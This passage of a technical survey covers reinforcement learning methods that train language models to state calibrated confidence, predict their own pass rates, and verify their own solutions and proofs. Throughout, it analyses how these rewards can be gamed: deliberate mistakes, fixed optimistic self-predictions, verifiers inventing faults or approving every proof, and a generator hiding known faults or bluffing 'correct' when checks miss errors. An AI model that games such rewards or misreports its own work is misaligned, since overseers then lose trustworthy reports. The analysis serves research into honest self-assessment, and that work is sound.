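Ma and colleagues object to training accuracy and calibration together. They argue that for an overconfident model, the update that improves calibration conflicts with the one that improves accuracy. Suppose a model answers the counting problem correctly half the time, giving 47 with 90% confidence, and wrongly the other half, giving 53 with 70% confidence. Its accuracy is 50% and its average confidence is 80%. Making the less confident responses more common would lower its average confidence, but it would also make the wrong answer more common. The proof assumes, as in this example, that more confident responses are more often right.

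The proof also assumes that accuracy stays fixed while confidence moves towards it. In the example, the model could shrink the gap by answering 47 more often. At 60% accuracy, its average confidence would be 82%, so the gap would fall from 30 points to 22. It could also keep its answers and state lower confidence. Damani and colleagues had already proved that the policy with the highest RLCR reward is both accurate and calibrated, so any conflict between the two must arise before training reaches that policy.

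Training may still run into one in practice. Ma and colleagues compared RLCR with ordinary GRPO on Qwen3-8B and had both models state their confidence in words. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Test | GRPO | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, 500 problems | 88.0 | 90.2 |
| AMC 2023 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| AMC 2024 | 58.9 | 60.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 32.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 28.3 | 24.1 |
| Average | 57.4 | 56.5 |

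RLCR did better on the three tests where the model usually succeeds and worse on the two where it usually fails. The reward formula suggests a reason. A model that honestly states its chance of success, p, earns an average reward of p². Raising p from 10% to 20% therefore gains only 0.03, compared with 0.10 under a reward for correctness alone, while raising it from 80% to 90% gains 0.17. RLCR thus gives a weaker incentive to improve on questions the model fails more than half the time. This can't be the whole explanation, because RLCR also trailed slightly on an easy set of programming problems, and each AIME test has only 30 problems.

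How much accuracy RLCR loses also depends on the comparison. When Ma and colleagues read GRPO's confidence from token probabilities instead of having the model state it, GRPO averaged 60.4%, nearly four points above RLCR. RLCR trailed correctness-only training by about two points at most in Tan and colleagues' experiments, and by less than one point in Damani and colleagues' experiments on the subjects the models had trained on.

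Ma and colleagues' alternative, DCPO, computes separate advantages for the two parts of a response, rewarding the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness and the confidence tokens only for calibration. Average accuracy was 60.8%, with a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 0.139 for RLCR. When they used the same rewards without separating them, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the calibration error rose to 0.258. The separation also removes the incentive for deliberate mistakes, because a wrong answer no longer earns reward for the calibration of the confidence that follows it.

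DCPO's confidence reward has its own flaw, because it uses the absolute gap between the stated confidence and a target instead of the squared gap. The target blends the success rate of the question's whole group of rollouts with whether this particular answer was right. Tan and colleagues point out that this reward isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose the blend is half and half, and the model is right 70% of the time but can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The target is then 0.85 after a right answer and 0.35 after a wrong one. Since right answers are more common, the model minimizes the average gap by always stating 85%. A squared gap would fix this, because the best confidence would be the average of the targets, which is 70%.

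Separating the two rewards isn't always better. Damani and colleagues took a model they had already trained for correctness and gave it calibration rewards only for its analysis and confidence. It kept its accuracy on HotpotQA, but its calibration error was 0.08 and its AUROC 0.53, compared with 0.03 and 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that such a model may be a poor starting point, or that learning the two skills together helps with both. This doesn't contradict the DCPO result, because DCPO trains both skills together from the start. The evidence so far suggests that joint training reduces accuracy only slightly on questions a model can usually answer, and that separate advantages are worth trying when most of the questions are hard.

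## October 2025 onward: rewarding predictions about one's own attempts

With RLCR, a model states its confidence after it has reasoned and answered. A model can also predict how it will do before it starts. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to do this from labelled examples in 2022. Kim, Jang and Yang (2026) made it part of reinforcement learning in *Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models*. They introduced their method as MASA in October 2025 and later renamed it MAPR, for Meta-Awareness via Predictive Reward.

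### MAPR: predicting the pass rate, length and concepts

For each training question, the model writes 16 solutions. Separately, and without seeing them, it responds eight times to a second prompt. Each response predicts how many of eight attempts would succeed, how many tokens a correct solution would take, and which mathematical concepts it would need. The reward for a response is the average of three scores:

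- **Difficulty:** 0.01^|p − p̂|, where p is the share of the 16 solutions that are right and p̂ is the predicted share. Being off by one attempt in eight costs nearly half the score.
- **Length:** 1 if the predicted length falls between those of the shortest and longest correct solutions, and 0 otherwise. If no solution is correct, the score is 0.
- **Concepts:** the share of the listed concepts that appear in more correct solutions than wrong ones. Concepts already named in the question don't count, since the model could simply copy them.

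Suppose 12 of the 16 solutions to the counting problem are right, and the right ones are 200 to 600 tokens long. The model predicts a success rate of 7/8, a length of 400 tokens, and the concepts "inclusion–exclusion" and "prime numbers". The difficulty score is 0.01^0.125, or about 0.56, and the length score is 1. If "inclusion–exclusion" appears mostly in right solutions and "prime numbers" mostly in wrong ones, the concept score is 0.5, and the reward is about 0.69.

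A solution's reward depends only on whether it is correct. GRPO compares solutions with each other and predictions with each other, so the model can still learn to predict better from questions it always solves.

The method needs an answer key because all three scores depend on knowing which solutions are right, although Kim and colleagues describe it as needing no external supervision. The model cannot influence the key, but it produces the attempts whose results it predicts.

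The difficulty score is also not a proper scoring rule. If a model assigns a 60% chance to always solving a question and a 40% chance to never solving it, predicting a pass rate of 1 earns 0.60 on average, while predicting the expected pass rate of 0.6 earns 0.12. The score therefore rewards predicting the most likely pass rate, which is reasonable if the prediction will decide whether to attempt the question.

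### Skipping questions without attempting them

In a variant called MAPR-efficient, after 80 training steps, the model makes its predictions before it writes any solutions. If the eight predicted pass rates barely differ and average 0 or 1, the training code skips the question. (Self-play systems like R-Zero also look for questions of middling difficulty, but they find them by having the solver answer each one several times.) The code also cuts off any solution that runs well past the predicted length of a correct one.

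A wrong decision to skip a question is hard to notice because the model never attempts it. Kim and colleagues therefore checked the skipping rule on unused questions. They also found that correct solutions tended to be about as long as predicted, while wrong ones ran longer, which supports the cutoff. They never reconsider a skipped question, even though the model might later become able to solve it. This matters little in their experiments because they go through the questions only once.

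### What MAPR gained

The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics tests for three Qwen3 base models.

| Model size | GRPO | GRPO with MAPR | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 42.5 | 49.5 | 7.0 |
| 8 billion | 51.2 | 55.7 | 4.5 |
| 14 billion | 56.8 | 60.6 | 3.8 |

The paper's most striking figure is an 83% relative gain on AIME 2025, where the smallest model's score rose from 11.8% to 21.6%, or about three more problems out of 30. Llama and Gemma models gained less than two points on average over four tests. On logic, science and coding tests, the 14-billion-parameter model gained about one point or less.

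Extra computation doesn't explain the gains. The predictions make up only 15.5% of the tokens, and both versions of MAPR were more accurate than GRPO after equal training time. The efficient version reached GRPO's accuracy 1.28 times as fast as GRPO, but skipping and cutting off solutions made it slightly less accurate than full MAPR.

Rewarding all three predictions worked better overall than rewarding any one of them, but the smallest model's gain depended heavily on the base used in the difficulty score. When Kim and colleagues lowered the base from 0.01 to 0.005, which penalizes errors slightly more, that model's average fell to 43.7%, barely above GRPO's. The 8-billion-parameter model's average varied by only about a point.

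### RLMF: predicting whether one's confidence is faithful

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF), which trains a model to follow each sentence with a stated confidence that matches its internal confidence. To do this, it uses a second self-assessment. After the model writes a response, the training code prompts it with that response to rate, from 0 to 1, how confident it is that the stated confidences match its internal ones.

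The researchers estimate internal confidence from agreement between samples. Another model, Qwen3-32B, compares each sentence with other responses to the same question. Each response scores 1 if it agrees with the sentence, 0 if it contradicts it, and 0.5 if it does neither. The average score is the sentence's internal confidence. This is only a proxy, and it depends partly on Qwen3-32B's classifications, although the researchers checked 300 of them by hand and found almost no errors.

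The actual faithfulness of a response, F_actual, is the share of its sentences whose stated confidence is within 0.1 of the internal estimate. If F_pred is the model's prediction, the accuracy of that prediction is

Z = 1 − (F_pred − F_actual)²

Let f be a rollout's faithfulness reward and o the sum of its other rewards, for correctness, ordinary calibration and format. With f̄ and ō as the group averages, the advantage is

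A = (o − ō) + (f − f̄)·(1 + Z) if f is above f̄

A = (o − ō) + (f − f̄) otherwise

Suppose a response has four sentences with stated confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and the internal estimates are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5. Two of the four match, so actual faithfulness is 0.5. If the model predicted a faithfulness of 0.9, Z is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. The faithfulness reward is 12 times 1 minus the average squared gap, or 12 × 0.95 = 11.4. In a group that averages 10.8, this response is 0.6 above average, and multiplying by 1 + Z = 1.84 raises that to 1.10. A perfect prediction would have raised it to 1.20, so a large error in self-assessment reduces this part of the response's advantage by only about 8%. In a group that averages 11.6, the response would be 0.2 below average, and its prediction would make no difference.

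It makes sense to leave below-average rollouts unscaled because their faithfulness term is negative, and multiplying it by 1 + Z would penalize a rollout more for an accurate prediction than for a poor one. When Liu and colleagues scaled every rollout, Llama-3.1-8B's average faithfulness score fell from 0.84 to 0.69 and its accuracy from 41% to 19%.

The rule also prevents an exploit. If Z were a reward in its own right, a model could state badly matched confidences, predict a faithfulness of 0 and still earn the full reward for self-knowledge. The researchers tried such a reward and saw a tendency towards this kind of hacking. With Z in place of the faithfulness reward, Llama scored 0.71 for faithfulness and 21% for accuracy, compared with 0.80 and 41% for RLMF on similarly unselected data. Counting Z only when faithfulness passed a fixed threshold raised the faithfulness score to as much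 as 0.83, but accuracy stayed below 30%.

### The 63% gain over standard reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions from PopQA, which mostly covers obscure people and works, and tested on ten datasets. Their faithfulness score weights every part of the model's range of internal confidence equally. A perfect score is 1, and confidence unrelated to the internal estimate scores about 0.5. "Standard RL" in the table uses the same rewards and training questions as RLMF but omits the factor 1 + Z.

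| Model and training | Faithfulness | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 0.60 | 31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, standard RL | 0.77 | 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RLMF | 0.84 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.54 | 55 |
| Qwen3-8B, standard RL | 0.51 | 59 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLMF | 0.83 | 57 |

The paper's claim that RLMF improves on standard RL by "up to 63%" comes from Qwen, which scored 0.83 with RLMF and 0.51 with standard RL. But standard RL had left Qwen slightly worse than no training. Standard RL improved faithfulness on PopQA from 0.53 to 0.75 but failed on other datasets, dropping from 0.54 to 0.20 on one about detecting false statements. The researchers also report that models trained with standard RL often produced gibberish, which RLMF mostly prevented. For Llama, where standard RL worked, the gain from RLMF was 9%.

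Accuracy did not suffer much. Both models answered more questions correctly than before training, and Qwen lost two points compared with standard RL.

Reinforcement learning used only PopQA, but the models had already had supervised training on examples from all ten tasks, labelled with measured internal confidences. This makes the results on other datasets less surprising. Without the supervised training, Qwen's score after RLMF was 0.69.

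Small changes to the formula also had large effects. Llama scored 0.77 with the plain gap in Z instead of the squared gap, 0.62 with the gap raised to the power ¾, and 0.74 with its square root. Since ¾ lies between the other two powers, there is no obvious reason for it to do worst, and some of these differences may be chance variation between training runs.

### Becoming easier to predict

A model rewarded for predicting its own attempts can earn more reward by learning to predict them better or by making them more predictable. The two training methods differ in how much they encourage the model to make its attempts more predictable.

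In MAPR, the reward for a good prediction goes only to the prediction, so a solution earns nothing extra for being easy to predict, much as Absolute Zero's solver earns nothing for failing on purpose. The predictor and solver share weights, so training on predictions can still change how the model solves problems, but the reward doesn't favour changes that make the results more predictable. Ordinary GRPO may still make them more predictable, since it tends to make a model's answers more consistent. Predictions could then improve without any gain in self-knowledge. A comparison with plain GRPO suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. The GRPO-trained model kept predicting pass rates above 0.8 when its true rate was much lower, while the MAPR-trained model's predictions dropped during the first 80 steps and then followed its true rate.

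RLMF, by contrast, reinforces the response and not the prediction, which the training code asks for separately. Among responses with above-average faithfulness, it favours those that the model predicted well. If a model always predicts 0.9, Z rises from 0.84 to 0.99 as its actual faithfulness rises from 0.5 to 0.8, though the model has learned nothing about itself. Liu and colleagues report that Z increased during training and interpret this as better self-monitoring, but the same trend could occur if responses became more faithful while the prediction stayed fixed and optimistic.

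The faithfulness reward adds a stronger incentive, because a model can match its stated confidence to its internal confidence by changing either one. For example, a model might give 32 one-sentence responses to the counting problem, all stating 90% confidence, with 24 answering 53 and eight answering 47. Agreement between samples then gives internal confidences of about 0.75 for 53 and 0.25 for 47.

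| Reward | Answer 53 (wrong) | Answer 47 (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (weight 12) | 11.73 | 6.93 |
| Correctness (weight 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary calibration (weight 1) | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| Total | 11.92 | 8.92 |

The wrong answer scores three points higher because it is the common one, so the update pushes the model towards giving it every time. This is close to using majority voting as the reward, because the answer key has too little weight to change which answer scores higher. A response that answered 47 with 25% confidence would score higher than either, at about 13.4, so the model also has an honest way to improve. The formula alone doesn't determine which of these two behaviours the model will learn.

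On PopQA, the trained models still gave answers with low internal confidence, and they were about as faithful there as elsewhere, which suggests that they did not simply become sure of everything. The average faithfulness score would not have revealed that problem, since it covers only the range of internal confidence that a model shows. Comparing the models' accuracy with that of standard RL wouldn't reveal it either, because standard RL has the same faithfulness reward.

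*Looking Inward* (2024), an earlier study of models trained to predict their own behaviour, used a more direct control. The researchers resampled the test prompts so that behaviour before and after training was about equally varied, and their results held. Neither MAPR nor RLMF reports this check. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour and then asked it to predict what it would do. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so they had at least partly adjusted to the change.

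Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found a related problem with training on a fixed record of a model's past behaviour. The training improved the model's predictions about the recorded behaviour but also changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model behaved before training. MAPR and RLMF avoid this during training by checking each prediction against current attempts.

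### Self-knowledge or better training data?

The model's ratings of its own faithfulness also determined which questions it trained on. Standard RL used the same selection, so the selection doesn't explain RLMF's lead over it. With randomly chosen questions, RLMF still scored about 0.79 for Llama and 0.76 for Qwen, so choosing questions by the model's ratings added roughly 0.05 and 0.07.

Even that contribution may depend little on accurate self-assessment. In a separate test on Llama with standard RL, training on only the highest-rated questions left the model overconfident where its internal confidence was low, and training on only the lowest-rated ones left it underconfident where internal confidence was high. Training on both gave a better balance and a score of 0.77. The rival strategy differed both in choosing questions by measured faithfulness and in taking only the worst. When both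 strategies took only the lowest-scoring questions, choosing by self-rating scored 0.75 and choosing by measurements averaged over 20 responses scored 0.74. The main benefit therefore seems to come from the variety of questions, though a self-rating takes much less compute than 20 extra responses.

Some evidence counts against another possible explanation, that RLMF works simply by giving faithful responses more weight. Raising the factor from 1 + Z to 2 + Z lowered Llama's score from 0.84 to 0.76, and in early experiments without Z, doubling the weight of the faithfulness reward also made results worse. A cleaner test would shuffle the values of Z among the above-average responses, so that the same boosts were assigned at random, but the published tests of the formula don't include one.

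The choice of questions is easier to rule out as the reason for MAPR's gains, because the full version trains on the same questions as GRPO and gains more than the version that skips some. But MAPR's predictions could help by teaching the model about mathematics instead of about itself. For example, the concept score rewards naming ideas that separate right solutions from wrong ones, which is useful to anyone attempting the problem.

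An experiment by Kim and colleagues gives some support for this. They gave concepts predicted by the MAPR model as hints to a separate model trained with plain GRPO, and that model's average rose from 51.2% to 54.1%, more than half of MAPR's gain. The same hints did not raise the MAPR model's average. The evidence is inconclusive because the researchers picked hints with high concept scores, and computing those scores requires knowing which solutions are right. Some information from the answer key may therefore have leaked into the hints.

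Their main argument for self-knowledge is that accuracy rose more steeply with the prediction reward than with the number of training steps. But part of that relationship is built into the reward. The length score is always 0 when every solution is wrong, and a concept can't score unless some solution is right, so a model that solves more problems tends to get a higher prediction reward even if it predicts no better.

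This work lacks a comparison between predictions about oneself and predictions about others. Blandfort and Pawar compared the two in twelve models, using nine behavioural tests on topics such as giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and general ability. When models saw the exact test questions and predicted their own behaviour, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with what they did. The correlation was 0.28 when the same questions were about "capable AI agents in general", and 0.35 when a model's behaviour was predicted from other models' predictions about themselves.

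Self-knowledge could help least in predicting ability, because models largely find the same subjects hard. Only about 4% of the reliable variation in scores across subjects was specific to a model. A model's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the other models' average scores, but only 0.43 with its own predictions. Models may differ more on individual questions, which MAPR uses, than on whole subjects. Still, a model could learn to predict most of its pass rates by learning what is hard for models in general. Training a second MAPR model to predict some other model's pass rates, lengths and concepts would show how much of the benefit depends on predicting the model's own attempts.

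## November 2025 onward: rewarding models for finding faults in their own work

A user who sees a stated confidence of 30% knows that the answer may be wrong, but not where the mistake is. Other methods train a model to judge a finished solution, and the more ambitious ones also train it to list the solution's faults. As with confidence, these methods need a way to check whether the model's judgement is right, and the early ones used an answer key.

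### Rewarding the right verdict

*Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, May 2025) introduced a forerunner called RISE. The model first solves mathematics problems, and a program gives each solution 1 for a right final answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted one. The training code then puts some of these solutions into a new prompt, which explains the scoring and asks for a critique and a score. The model earns the full reward if its score matches the program's. Each PPO update trains the model on both tasks. If a solution to the counting problem gives the wrong answer 53, any critique that scores it −0.5 earns the full reward, whatever faults it mentions.

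Writing a critique of every solution is expensive. In October 2025, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, showed that a model can give its verdict in a single token. They chose a token z that the model never normally uses and looked at its probability π(z) just after the end of a solution. The verdict is

score = 0.1 × (log π(z) + 23)

For two of the three models, the log probability starts near −23 for any solution, so the score is near 0. Training pushes the score towards 1 after right solutions and keeps it near 0 after wrong ones. A score of 1 corresponds to a log probability of −13, or a probability of about two in a million, so the model still almost never writes the token. A score above 0.5 counts as a verdict of "correct".

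The table compares both methods with ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics tests. All scores are percentages. For RISE, the verdict score is the share of verdicts that were correct. For LaSeR, it is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy in judging its correct solutions and its accuracy in judging its incorrect ones.

| Method and starting model | Right answers, ordinary RL | Right answers, with method | Verdict score, ordinary RL | Verdict score, with method |
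|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.0 | 24.4 | 26.8 | 74.5 |
| RISE, Qwen2.5-3B | 32.5 | 33.5 | 35.8 | 74.3 |
| RISE, Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7 | 42.9 | 46.6 | 69.2 |
| LaSeR, OctoThinker-3B | 30.8 | 32.8 | 51.0 | 72.5 |
| LaSeR, Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8 | 42.7 | 49.2 | 79.6 |
| LaSeR, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 45.0 | 45.5 | 38.8 | 77.6 |

Both methods improved verdicts much more than answers. RISE's verdict scores can overstate a model's skill, however, because a model can score well by giving every answer the same verdict. The smallest model got only 24.4% of its answers right, so it could have scored about 75% by marking everything wrong, assuming its answers were properly formatted. On AIME 2024 it got 2.9% right, and its verdict score was 85%, below the 97% it would have earned by marking everything wrong. The 7-billion-parameter model did show some skill. It correctly judged 84% of its own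 solutions to 500 MATH problems, compared with 75% for approving everything. LaSeR's measure is stricter, because a model that gives the same verdict every time scores 0.

LaSeR was less successful outside mathematics. During training on general reasoning questions, its verdict score stayed between 65% and 70%. For mathematics, Yang and colleagues based a tenth of the advantage on the model's own score and the rest on the answer key. For general reasoning, they left the model's score out of the advantage because noisy verdicts made performance worse.

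RISE also showed that a model should practise on its current mistakes. When the researchers had it practise judging solutions from an earlier trained model instead, its verdicts got much worse, though it solved problems about as well. SCoRe had used reinforcement learning for a similar reason.

### Training only on verdicts

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested whether training a model to check solutions also makes it better at solving problems. The model wrote solutions, judged whether each was right, and was rewarded only for verdicts that matched the answer key. Each batch had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so marking everything wrong would earn no more than guessing. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests for three Qwen2.5 models.

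| What training rewards | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Verdicts only | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 |
| Both in every step | 21.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 |
| Answers and verdicts in turn | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 |

Training on verdicts alone worked about as well as training on answers alone and produced shorter solutions. The largest model's solutions averaged 1,152 tokens, compared with 4,458 after training on answers. Alternating the two tasks gave the best average for two of the three models.

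The answer-trained models may have been a weak baseline for this comparison. After answer training, the largest model solved 70.9% of the 500 MATH problems. In the RISE experiments, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 73.8% without further training, though with different sampling settings. Chen and colleagues' verdict-trained model reached 74.7%, so both kinds of training may have added little on this test.

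Another experiment gives better evidence that verdict training affects how a model reasons. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite the beginnings of solutions to 1,545 problems to include mistakes, then asked models to continue from there. The verdict-trained model recovered more often than either the untrained or the answer-trained one. To recover, a model has to both notice the mistake (monitoring) and change course (control).

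Chen and colleagues also conclude that learning to answer does not teach a model to check, but this was less true of their largest model. When it judged another model's solutions, its accuracy rose from 64.5% to 68.8% after answer training and to 69.5% after verdict training. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 45.6% to only 46.0% after answer training, but to 62.3% after verdict training.

### A verifier for proofs

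A proof can reach a true conclusion through faulty steps, so comparing its last line with an answer key is not enough. DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* trains one model to find faults in proofs and uses it to train another to write proofs and criticize them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) began with 17,503 competition problems. A DeepSeek model wrote proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them:

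- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound logic but minor errors or missing details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or gap

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults and gives a score. If s is the experts' score and s′ is the verifier's, its reward is

R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where R_format is 1 if the response has the required format and 0 otherwise. This reward has the same weakness as RISE's, because it ignores the description of the faults. Suppose a proof about the counting problem adds 33 and 20, forgets the overlap and concludes that the total is 53. The experts give it 0. A verifier that gives it 0 for double-counting earns the full reward, but so does one that gives it 0 because there are supposedly only 32 multiples of 3. There are 33, so that fault is invented.

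### A second model checks the faults

To close this loophole, DeepSeek had experts grade the verifier's analyses and trained a meta-verifier to predict their grades. It gives 0 if every reported fault is invented and 0.5 if only some are real. If every reported fault is real, or the analysis reports none, it gives 1 unless the analysis is inaccurate in other ways or its score doesn't fit the faults it lists. The verifier's reward becomes

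R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × meta-verifier's grade

The table shows what different analyses of the proof that ends in 53 would earn.

| Verifier's analysis | Score given | Reward before | Meta-verifier's grade | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the double-counting | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports the double-counting and an invented fault | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reports only an invented fault | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
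| Reports no fault | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the meta-verifier gives full marks to an analysis that misses an obvious error, because its instructions are to check the faults that the verifier reports, not to look for others. Only the experts' score penalizes the omission. If the meta-verifier's grade were the whole reward, the verifier could always earn 1 by approving every proof.

Even with both terms, the reward favours reporting no faults over inventing one. If the experts gave a proof 0.5, a verifier that finds no faults and gives it 1 earns 0.5, while a verifier that gives it 0.5 but supports that score only with invented faults earns 0.

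After the change, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held out from training, and the predicted scores were as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and these quality grades, so some of the increase could come from analyses that get higher grades without being better. Zhou's hidden-anchor audit found this problem in models trained against a judge. New expert grades would show whether the analyses improved, but the paper doesn't report any for this comparison.

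DeepSeek's meta-verifier and the meta-judge in Meta-Rewarding both evaluate judgements. The meta-verifier learned from expert grades, while the meta-judge was the model in training and had no outside grades to correct it. Checking a reported fault is also easier than finding one, because the report shows where to look.

Other researchers have since adopted the idea. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier trained with GRPO on a meta-verifier's reward, which depends on agreement with expert judgements. The system runs the verifier eight times on each proof and accepts the proof only if all eight runs accept it. It scored 82.1 on the benchmark's measure of verification, well above GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting.

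### Rewarding an honest self-analysis

DeepSeek then trained a generator to write proofs, using the verifier's score as the reward. When the researchers asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore had it follow each proof with a self-analysis in the verifier's format, and rewarded both parts:

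R = R_format × (0.76 × s + 0.24 × R_Z)

R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) × meta-verification grade of the self-analysis

Here, s is the verifier's score for the proof and s′ is the generator's own score. The table assumes that the response has the right format and that the self-analysis gets a meta-verification grade of 1, except where the generator invents a fault.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's self-analysis | Reward for proof | Reward for self-analysis | Total |
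|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 1 | Wrong, with an invented fault | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | Minor errors | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | Correct | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0 | Wrong, with a real fault | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 | Correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a proof is wrong, the generator earns up to 0.24 for admitting it and nothing for claiming that the proof is correct. It can earn up to 1 by fixing the fault before it finishes and recognizing that the resulting proof is correct. The prompt also includes an explanation of the scoring and a warning that the worst response is a wrong solution presented as correct.

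These incentives depend on the verifier catching the fault. Suppose the generator knows about a real fault, and the verifier has a chance v of missing it and giving the proof 1 instead of 0. Claiming that the proof is correct earns v on average. Admitting the fault earns 0.76 if the verifier misses it and 0.24 if the verifier catches it, for an average of

0.76v + 0.24(1 − v) = 0.24 + 0.52v

The generator earns the same expected reward for hiding a fault as for admitting it when the verifier misses that kind of fault half the time. If the verifier misses it more often, hiding it earns more. Changing the weights on the proof and self-analysis rewards would not move this threshold, because both strategies earn the same for the proof and differ only in the reward for the self-analysis.

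The reward could also encourage deliberate mistakes in one unusual case. If the generator can't find the fault in its best proof, and that proof has less than a 24% chance of passing, it would get a higher average reward by inserting an obvious error and reporting it. If it could find a real gap, reporting that would earn at least as much reward. Shao and colleagues don't report any deliberate errors of this kind.

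### Replacing the experts

As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and the verifier needs new labelled proofs to keep up. DeepSeek eventually automated the labelling:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports faults, several meta-verification runs vote on whether they are real.
3. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score pass this vote, that score becomes the proof's label.
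4. If no analysis reports a fault that passes the vote, the label is 1. The remaining proofs go to experts, or the system discards them.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labelling. The paper reports that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but it gives no figures.

Repeated checking works well for faults that the verifier sometimes detects. If each analysis has an independent 10% chance of finding a fault, at least one of 64 analyses will find it 99.9% of the time. But running the verifier more often doesn't help with a kind of fault it never detects, and the flawed proof gets a label of 1. The generator may miss the same faults, because each round of its training starts from the latest verifier. The external check then consists of what the models learned from earlier expert grades, plus any later spot checks.

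A program can check proofs written in a formal language such as Lean, but DeepSeekMath-V2 works with proofs in ordinary language.

### Who graded the results

Some of the published results depend on DeepSeek's own verifier, and mathematicians graded the others.

| Test | Result | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| 91 in-house competition problems, one attempt | Higher scores than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | DeepSeek's verifier |
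| 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), repeated refinement | Scores rose with more rounds of refinement | DeepSeek's verifier |
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, a university competition | 118 of 120 points | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google DeepMind's Deep Think on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half | Experts |

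The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini is the weakest evidence, because only DeepSeek's generator had been trained to satisfy this kind of verifier.

In the refinement test, the generator wrote a proof and a self-analysis, then tried to fix the faults it found. It stopped after giving itself a perfect score or making eight attempts. The researchers ran this 32 times per problem. The proofs the generator rated highest also scored better with the verifier than the average final proof. This shows that the generator's self-assessment agrees with the verifier, which training rewarded, but it is weaker evidence that the self-assessment is correct.

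The competition results are much stronger evidence about the proofs. On the Putnam, the best human score was 90. These results came from a computationally intensive search that started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof. The model then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, using analyses that reported faults. The final generator both wrote and checked the proofs. Its proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on problems it didn't fully solve, it typically identified the real faults. So the model's self-assessment was good enough to guide a successful search, at least with this much computation.

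None of the published experiments isolates the effect of the reward for self-analysis. That would require training a second generator without the 0.24 term and comparing the two. The generator was poor at judging its own proofs when the researchers only prompted it to, which suggests that the extra reward helped. But the earlier verifier training could also explain some of the final model's ability, and the number of attempts could explain much of the search's success.

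### When bluffing pays

With this reward, the generator does not benefit on average from falsely claiming correctness, as long as the verifier catches the fault more than half the time. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what happens when nothing checks the claim. In its main tasks, the model judges whether a given program is correct or whether a statement follows from given facts and rules, rather than looking for faults in its own work.

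In the programming task, the model sees a short Python function and a description of what it should do. It can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which a program can check by running the function on that input. Or it can answer "correct", which tests can't fully confirm, because a function may pass every test and still fail on some other input. One function in the experiment should return the nth term of an arithmetic progression but computes a + (n − 2)d instead of a + (n − 1)d. For a = 1, n = 5 and d = 2, it returns 7 instead of 9, which proves that the function is wrong.

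Suppose "correct" always earns b, and "buggy" earns r if the input reveals a bug and 0 otherwise. If the model finds a working input in a share p of its attempts on buggy programs, an attempt earns p × r on average. Calling a buggy program correct is a bluff that always earns b. The honest answer earns more only when

p × r / b > 1

One of the models, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coder, had a success rate of 0.735 before reinforcement learning, and the bluff earned b = 0.3. An honest attempt therefore earns more than the bluff on average only if r is above 0.3 / 0.735, or about 0.41. It earns an average of 0.285 with r = 0.388 and 0.375 with r = 0.51.

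Kalai and colleagues derived the same kind of threshold for abstaining, but here researchers can measure the success rate before training because a program checks the attempts. The formula assumes a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation; dividing would move the threshold.

Bottman and Oblomkov could have checked whether the answer "correct" was right, because they had made the buggy programs themselves. They rewarded that answer without checking it so that these programs would represent ones with bugs that tests miss. The table gives the coder's results in percent. Before reinforcement learning, the coder correctly identified 66% of buggy programs and 80% of correct ones.

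| r | p × r / b | Buggy programs called buggy, step 10 | Lowest point | Step 100 | Correct programs called correct, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
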